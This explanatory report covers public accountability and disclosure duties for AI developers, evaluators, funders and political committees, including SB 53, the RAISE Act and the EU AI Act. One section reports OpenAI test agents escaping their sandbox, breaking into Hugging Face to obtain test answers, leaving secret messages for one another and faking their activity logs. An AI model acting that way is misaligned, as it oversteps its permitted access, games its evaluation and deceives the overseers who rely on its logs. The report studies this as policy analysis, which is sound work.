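# Public accountability and disclosure for organisations that seek to shape AI development

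## What accountability means and which organisations are in question

Public accountability is the practice of making people and organisations with power answer to others for how they use it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the organisations in question are the companies that train the most capable models, the outside bodies that test those models, the institutes and campaign groups that argue about the risks, the funders who pay for much of that work, and the political committees that spend on elections to get the laws they want. All of them try to influence how AI develops, and none are elected. Scrutiny usually starts with disclosure, the release of specified information to the public or to a named recipient such as a regulator, because people can't question conduct they don't know about.

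The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I made England's property holders give a count of their possessions, which royal agents recorded in the Domesday Books. Now authorities answer to citizens instead. The term is also now used so broadly that the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition.

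### The parts of an accountability relation

Accountability, for Bovens, is a relation between an actor and a forum, the forum being whoever the actor answers to: a court, a regulator, a parliament, a journalist. The definition has seven parts:

1. there is a relationship between an actor and a forum;
2. the actor has an obligation
3. to explain and justify
4. its conduct;
5. the forum can ask questions;
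6. the forum can pass judgment;
7. the actor may face consequences.

An arrangement that lacks one of these may still be useful, but it is something other than accountability.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, went through most of this in 2026 when it wanted to sell shares to the public. US securities law required it to give the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the share markets, a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks. SEC staff review such statements and send back questions. The process carried a consequence because, as Anthropic (2026) noted on filing, it could not sell the shares until the statement took effect. The example doesn't fit Bovens's account exactly, since he treats accountability as looking back at past conduct and the SEC's review came before the sale. The review was also narrow, because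 the SEC checks whether investors have the information they need and has no mandate to decide whether the models are safe. Calling a company "accountable" therefore means little without specifying to whom and for what.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens requires at least the possibility of a sanction, because this distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. The sanction need not be used in practice, and someone other than the forum can impose it. An audit office, for example, exposes waste and leaves parliament to apply pressure. Similarly, a body that tests AI models has no power to fine a developer, but its findings can give a regulator or a large customer reason to act.

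In many AI arrangements, the obligation to answer is weaker. Bovens accepts informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, so a developer that invites outside testers can count as accountable to them. But the developer has to feel bound to come forward, and it is under no obligation if it can stop answering whenever the questions become awkward.

There are at least five kinds of forum: political (legislators, voters), legal (courts), administrative (auditors, inspectors), professional (peers) and social (interest groups, customers). Each applies its own standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Forums in turn face the problem of many hands. An AI model passes through teams for data, training, testing and release, so an outsider can rarely tell who decided what. Courts and regulators often avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation to account.

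Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union. His definition of accountability also fits private bodies such as technology start-ups, but only two of his three reasons for wanting accountability apply to them fully. Those two are that accountability checks concentrations of power and that it makes institutions learn from their mistakes. The third is that it lets citizens control those who govern on their behalf. Citizens never gave a start-up any authority, so this reason applies only indirectly, through the state.

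### Transparency, disclosure, responsibility and legitimacy

Transparency is how much outsiders can find out about an organisation, whether or not it owes them an answer. If a developer posts a 200-page report on the risks of its new model but takes no questions about it, the developer has been transparent, but nobody has held it to account.

An organisation can disclose information without making it public. Anthropic gave the SEC a draft of its registration statement confidentially on 1 June 2026. The regulator could read the company's account of its own risks, but everyone else could not, as MLex's *Anthropic submits confidential S-1 to SEC in advance of IPO* (2026) pointed out. Transparency can also come from leaks, without willing disclosure. When OpenAI made the same kind of confidential filing a week later, it explained why it was telling the public by saying "We expect it to leak so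 we're just announcing it", according to O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

Responsibility is harder to separate from accountability, and French and Spanish do not have separate words for the two. Responsibility concerns who had a duty or who caused something, and it does not require a forum. Engineers who skip a safety test before a release are responsible for what follows, even if no outsider learns that they skipped it.

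Legitimacy is whether others accept that an actor is entitled to its power. A super PAC is a US committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Even if it files every report on time and would be fined if it didn't, voters may still think that no AI investor should have that much say over who sits in Congress. In Bovens's view, accountability can build legitimacy only indirectly.

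Consultation also differs from accountability. A company that asks the public which rules its models should follow is gathering opinions before a decision, and accountability starts afterwards, when somebody makes the company justify its choice.

### Answering to those who gave the power, or to those who feel it

People who agree on the definition can still disagree about who the forum should be. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) describes such a disagreement between the World Bank and its critics. Bank officials thought the campaign groups answered to nobody, whereas the officials answered to their superiors and to the states that set up the Bank. The campaigners thought the Bank was unaccountable because it did not answer to the poor people its policies affected.

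Each side relied on a different model of accountability. In the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power, while in the participation model they answer to those whom their actions affect. A national election satisfies both, since the people who choose a government are also the people it governs. The difference between the models therefore rarely shows in domestic politics, but it is pronounced in AI.

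Under the delegation model, an AI company's managers answer to the shareholders who entrust them with power. Shareholders can be demanding, but Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect them to object to behaviour that benefits the firm but harms outsiders. The model works no better for non-profit groups. Activists start most of these groups on their own initiative, so no one delegated power to them, and few have a procedure for answering to anybody beyond members and financial contributors. A funder who can withdraw support comes closest to a principal. Delegation therefore makes it clear who is owed an account, but it excludes nearly everyone with a stake in AI.

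Participation includes the right people, those affected by a decision, but it is hard to define who they are. Grant and Keohane observe that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol would be entitled to join the deliberations of OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters. Advanced AI might plausibly affect everyone alive. Within one country, a legislature can stand in for the people affected, which is the best practical answer available, but it does not represent people abroad.

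Grant and Keohane list seven accountability mechanisms that operate in practice. Four rest mainly on delegation: hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability. Three rest on participation: market, peer and reputational accountability. Firms and campaign groups operating across borders face mostly the last three, which work only when information is widely available. Disclosure therefore matters more for the organisations in this report than for a government agency, which a minister can call to order in private. But information is not enough, because Grant and Keohane also require standards, and somebody strong enough to impose sanctions.

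Non-profits should be held accountable too, however good their intentions. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dump its Brent Spar installation at sea, alleging that it held 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation. Greenpeace then had to admit that it had greatly overestimated the oil, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figure. Grant and Keohane also cite a 2003 comparison by the One World Trust, which scored seven campaign groups, six firms and five intergovernmental bodies on the same criteria and found no significant difference between the three types. Eighteen organisations are too few to prove that the types are equally accountable, but the result does not support the assumption that charities are more accountable than the others.

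### The five kinds of organisation

**Frontier developers** train the most capable models. Their influence is the most direct, because they decide what to build, when to release it and with which safeguards. They also lobby, and they write safety policies that lawmakers may later borrow. Their legal positions differ. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company. xAI belongs to SpaceX (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), which listed in June 2026. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026). OpenAI is still private, and its chief executive has pushed a listing back to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also have unusual control structures.

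**Evaluators**, such as the non-profit METR, test models for dangerous abilities or review developers' safety claims. They seek influence through findings that developers and governments may rely on. Some, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are public bodies.

**Research and advocacy groups** publish studies, draft bills, brief officials and organise open letters. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute are examples that stress catastrophic risk. Trade associations that press for lighter rules are also in this group and should answer the same questions.

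**Funders** decide which of those groups can hire. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a prominent funder in AI safety. A funder can shape a whole field by choosing which questions get money, even if it publishes no arguments of its own.

**Political committees** try to change who makes the law. One example is Leading the Future, an industry-backed super PAC. Committees that favour stricter regulation have formed to oppose it.

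### What US law makes each legal form disclose

In the United States, an organisation's disclosure duties depend on its legal form and hardly at all on its influence over AI. A single network of allies can include a charity for research, a sister group for lobbying and a super PAC for elections.

Donors get the most protection. According to the IRS, the federal tax authority, tax-exempt organisations generally do not have to publish their contributors' names, with exceptions for private foundations and for political organisations under section 527 of the tax code. Under rules issued in May 2020, groups under section 501(c)(4), the "social welfare" category that may lobby freely and do some election work, no longer have to give donors' names even to the IRS, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020). They still report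 the amount given by each donor of $5,000 or more, and keep the names on file in case the IRS asks, according to Proskauer's *IRS Issues Final Regulations on Nonprofit Donor Disclosure Requirements* (2020).

The table gives the usual federal position. Small organisations have lighter duties, and some states add their own.

| Legal form | Owners, donors or clients | Grants and spending | Governance |
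|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | Owners stay private; a private share sale often triggers a short SEC notice of the sum raised | No public accounts | Basic state filing; the SEC notice names directors and executives |
| Listed company | Holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares | Audited annual and quarterly accounts; no general duty to list grants or political gifts | Directors, executive pay, voting rights, main risks |
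| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | Large donors' names go to the IRS but not the public | Total spending, lobbying totals, US organisations receiving over $5,000 | Board, officers, pay of top staff |
| Private foundation (a charity that usually has one main source of money) | Large contributors' names are public | Each grant, with recipient, sum and purpose; investments | Trustees, officers and their pay |
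| 501(c)(4) group | Sums only | Much as for a charity, plus reports of election advertising to the Federal Election Commission | Board, officers, pay of top staff |
| Limited liability company, privately held | Owners usually stay private | Nothing | Basic state filing |
| Donor-advised fund (a donor's account at a sponsoring charity) | Nothing on individual donors | The sponsor lists grants, but not which donor recommended each | The sponsor's board only |
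| Super PAC | Each donor above $200 a year, with employer and sum | Itemised spending, including the candidate each advertisement supports or opposes | Treasurer; no duty to name whoever directs strategy |
| Registered lobbyist | The client | Quarterly income or expenses, in rounded sums | Individual lobbyists, issues, and the chambers or agencies contacted, but not the officials |

A wealthy person who funds AI work through a limited liability company does not have to publish anything about it, but would have to list every grant if they made the same grants through a private foundation. When a 501(c)(4) group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's donor list shows the group's name but not who funded the group. Such spending is known as dark money.

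Tax returns are also less useful because they appear late. Charities must keep them open to inspection for three years, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*, but a charity that uses the calendar year and takes the full extension files in mid-November of the following year. A grant made in January 2025 might not become public until November 2026, which is a very long time in AI development.

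Anthropic's case shows most clearly how disclosure differs between private and listed companies. Its public filing of 26 October 2026 reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was non-cash accounting charges (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). It also disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). OpenAI, a direct rival valued at $852 billion in June, had not at that point disclosed how much money it was making, O'Brien noted, and as a private company it had no duty to. Yet the filing also showed that Anthropic's seven founders would keep 50.1% of the votes, so new shareholders will have access to detailed information but cannot outvote the founders.

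### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain requires private companies to disclose much more than the United States does. Every limited company files accounts at Companies House, a public register, and names its directors and anyone who controls more than a quarter of its shares or votes, though small firms can file less detail. Charities' donors can mostly stay anonymous, as in the United States. Legal limits on campaign spending leave little room for anything like a super PAC. Lobbying disclosure is weak because the statutory register covers only consultants who approach ministers or the most senior civil servants for a client, so an AI company's own staff need not appear on it. The European Union's Transparency Register covers in-house lobbyists, campaign groups and think tanks. Organisations must register to get certain access, such as meetings with commissioners, and non-commercial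 registrants must give their main sources of funding. Limited companies in the EU also file accounts in national registers, but public access to information about their ultimate owners narrowed in 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that had opened ownership registers to everyone.

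## What developers must publish about safety

The duties described so far apply to companies in any industry. California was the first US state to add duties specifically for developers of the most capable AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

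SB 53 is a cut-down successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits by independent assessors, a way to shut models down completely, and incident reports within 72 hours, and its fines would have risen with the cost of training. SB 53 has none of these provisions, and an analysis for the California Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

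The reasoning behind SB 53 is that lawmakers don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules, but waiting until they do could be dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to generate the missing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. In the law as enacted, the companies' role is much better developed than the public checks.

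### Who SB 53 covers, and for which risks

California's SB 53 classifies developers by computing power and revenue. The statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

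Most of the duties fall on large developers. A laboratory with billions of dollars in investment but nothing yet to sell would have only the lighter duties, however capable its model. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

SB 53 is concerned only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

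- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish anything about whether its chatbot discriminates against job applicants or leaks private messages, though either may break other laws.

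### The safety framework and the transparency report

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. The law lists ten topics for the framework, including how the company decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what it does then, whether it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

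The law sets hardly any minimum standard for the framework's contents. A company could describe a weak approach to all ten topics, follow it, and still comply.

The second public document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took to meet their frameworks. A system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

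SB 53 requires a developer to publish this report only if it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own staff does not have to publish a report on that model.

### What only the state sees

For catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, large developers instead send a summary of any assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, but according to a California Legislature bill analysis, amendments removed them from the public disclosure requirements.

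Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The initial report need only include the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents.

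Both kinds of document are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them by request. The Legislature exempted them because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is convincing for the details of an unfixed security hole, but much less so for a two-year-old summary of internal risks, which is still exempt because the exemption has no time limit.

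Other parts of government may not see these documents either. The office may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. From January 2027 it must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. Only a handful of companies train models this large, so it may be hard to conceal which company was involved without also leaving out details of the incident.

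### An attack that California did not count as reportable

The incident rules were tested within seven months. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its agents were responsible.

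SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum, and nobody was hurt, so only the fourth could apply. It requires that a model use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, that this happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and that it demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

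Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguable. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking in a closed environment, and its design didn't include an attack on a real company. The last condition looked hardest to meet, because the damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. A state official told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

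Later in August, investigators whom OpenAI had let in found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This is strong evidence of deception, which Arnold and Llerena had lacked information about in July. It doesn't settle whether there was a catastrophic risk, but it illustrates their main objection, which is that incident reports are meant to help find out what happened, yet SB 53 requires a developer to report only incidents that already meet conditions that often take an investigation to establish.

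The reporting requirement is narrow at least partly by design, since amendments to SB 53 limited certain categories of incident to those that cause harm. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That's fair, since companies deal with minor security problems all the time. But about 700 agents took part in this attack on an outside company, and if a reporting law doesn't clearly cover that, its threshold is too high. Lowering the threshold would add little work, because the report is only a few lines long. Arnold and Llerena propose that reporting should depend on whether an event would change what the government or the public believes about the risks, with longer deadlines for less urgent cases.

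### Redactions, penalties and enforcement

SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law creates no routine check on whether redactions are justified, but an investigator could demand the unredacted text.

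The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds is exempt. Separate provisions protect employees who report dangers.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Earlier drafts set the maximum at $10 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was making $1 million in sales about every 16 minutes. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Bad publicity and the risk of a wider investigation are probably bigger deterrents than the fine.

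OpenAI faced the wider investigation. In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and on 29 September he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

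The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance law in its heading, but not SB 53. California's unfair-competition statute lets the state rely on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still matter to the case. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public learned this figure from the lawsuit, which followed months of investigation, rather than through SB 53's reporting system.

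### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill than California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the two in autumn 2025, before the governor had signed RAISE. At that point, the New York bill would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

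What remains of New York's law is stricter than California's in a few respects. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York is also setting up an office for AI developers within its Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois has passed a third law of the same type, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Arnold and Llerena point out that all three define a critical safety incident in identical words. An event like the Hugging Face attack would therefore raise the same doubts in each state, and New York's shorter deadline makes no difference if an incident isn't reportable.

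### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires more disclosure than the American laws, but much of it goes to regulators. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

Every provider of such a model, apart from some open-source ones, must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and give businesses that build on the model enough information to use it properly. All providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, which SB 53 does not require.

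The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this category. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and, for each model, a report that explains why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They must publish summarised versions only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

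The code's deadlines for a first incident report range from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within 5 days, even if nobody was injured. The Hugging Face attack fits that description better than it fits California's, though it's less clear how the duty applies to a model that the company hasn't yet put on the European market.

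The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026, 3% would be almost $1 billion.

The European Commission may know more about an American model than California's government does. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that sign a confidentiality agreement, and they urge the United States to seek such an agreement. This would be an unusual way for a government to learn about companies on its own territory, but it would probably cost little.

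### Federal access without public disclosure

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the federal government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but events that month made the framework look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

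The public knows little about how the Trump administration's AI testing framework works. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about it.

By Bovens's definition of accountability, the arrangement makes developers more accountable to the government than SB 53 does. The government can examine the model itself, while California gets a company's summary, and being forced to withdraw a product is a much heavier penalty than a $1 million fine. However, outsiders cannot tell whether officials test the models well, apply the same standard to every company, or punish a firm for reasons unrelated to safety.

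Some secrecy is reasonable here. If officials find that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, the prompts that worked would be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm. But the government could publish the framework's rules, including which agency runs the tests, what counts as a failure, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal, without revealing anything dangerous about a model.

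The table sets the four main arrangements side by side.

| Arrangement | What the public sees | What only government sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework, material changes to it, a report with each release | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Incident reports, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
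| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summary of training content, some summaries of safety documents | Full frameworks and model reports, technical documentation on request, incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal arrangement of June 2026 | The executive order | The model, up to 30 days before release | No fine, but the government has used export controls |

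### Measuring how much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 13 companies a score out of 100 based on whether it disclosed specific facts. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. They include the top five sources of each type of training data and the hardware and energy used in training. The researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, but for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, they searched for the information themselves.

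The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The seven companies in the middle group, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models, and what effects that use has.

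The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because the team rewrote many of the indicators and added companies it hadn't scored before, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But companies scored in both years also dropped: Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. The new indicators could explain the small drops but are less likely to explain the largest ones, and the team found cases of companies withholding information they used to publish. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

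The index rewards disclosure rather than safety, so a developer that openly described reckless practices could score well. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers did considerably better. The total score gives no special weight to the facts that matter most for catastrophic risk. The team did find, however, that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its models. This gap is serious for safety because a model that has already seen the questions can score misleadingly well, so outsiders can't tell how far to trust the published results.

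The 2025 scores are from before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law has helped. The law probably won't raise scores much, because it doesn't require companies to publish information about data, computing power and usage, the areas where they scored worst.

### When a developer departs from its own framework

SB 53 depends heavily on companies keeping promises they wrote themselves. OpenAI's record in 2026 is a good test of how well that works.

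In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, argued that this rating also triggered the framework's promise to put in place safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although the wording was "ambiguous", and that the safety report released with the model had tried to clarify it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's reading may be correct, but the company clarified what its rule required in the same document in which it applied the rule to a new product.

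In May OpenAI published a second policy, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed to assess each new model for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, with specific safeguards for each tier. The EU's code of practice lists the same four risks, so OpenAI may well have written the framework as much for the EU as for California.

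OpenAI then made three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gave a tier in any category. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" of its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices aligned with particular regulations.

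This defence works for some of the four risks. OpenAI published evaluations of these models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. A court might accept that as a cyber assessment under a different name. But the framework has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment that same summer.

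The Midas Project has the better case on loss of control, judging by the published facts. If OpenAI assigned tiers for that risk, SB 53 required it to summarise those assessments and their results in its transparency reports, which seem to omit them. If it assigned none, it departed from its framework. OpenAI could reply that a summary needn't mention a tier, or that the framework allowed other ways of assessing the risk. No court has tested either argument yet.

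OpenAI could have avoided the problem by weakening its framework. SB 53 penalises companies for breaking the commitments in their frameworks, but not for replacing them with weaker ones. It would have let OpenAI delete the tiers altogether, provided that the company published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers should be able to change their frameworks, because safety methods date quickly and a company shouldn't have to keep running a test that no longer works. But the rule also encourages vague commitments, because a developer that states precisely what it will do is easier to catch breaking its word. KQED reported in the summer of 2026 that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks and grades nine leading companies, had warned that many frontier developers were quietly walking back their safety commitments. A minimum standard for the content of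 frameworks would limit how much developers could weaken them. Without one, SB 53 mostly ensures that outsiders can see when they do. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had to publish both the promise and the system cards.

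## Who can overrule an AI company's leaders

Outsiders who catch a developer breaking its promises can complain or go to a regulator, but neither is a quick way to stop a release. The company's directors are best placed to stop one, because they can instruct the chief executive or dismiss him. In Bovens's terms, the board is a forum with power over the executives. How much it can use that power depends on who picks the directors and how everyone else responds when the board acts.

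On 17 November 2023, the directors of the non-profit that then controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left. People still dispute what happened in the boardroom, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), although an independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety.

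OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss its chief executive. But they gave staff and investors very little explanation, and the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Any board that tries to overrule a popular chief executive will face the same difficulty, whatever its legal powers.

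### OpenAI since October 2025

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which makes grants.

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business, but its control comes from a special share called Class N. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) explains that this share gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and sole authority over "safety and security decisions". The Foundation could sell its whole 26% and still choose the directors. Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition critical of the company, and complain that OpenAI's articles never define a safety and security decision.

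State attorneys general police the use of charitable assets, so OpenAI had to satisfy two of them: Rob Bonta in California, where it operates, and Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it has its legal home. Bonta's staff investigated for a year and a half. They won concessions on charitable assets, on safety and on keeping the company in the state, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A memorandum of 27 October 2025 between OpenAI and Bonta sets out the terms, and Jennings obtained similar ones. The most important for control are these:

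- The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can demand changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own safety thresholds.
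- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and the Foundation had a year to find one more director who doesn't either.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

The rule that directors consider only the mission is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who must balance its public benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others affected by its conduct. If OpenAI's directors followed the rule to the letter, they would not weigh the cost of a delay against a real safety concern, even if that cost was billions of dollars.

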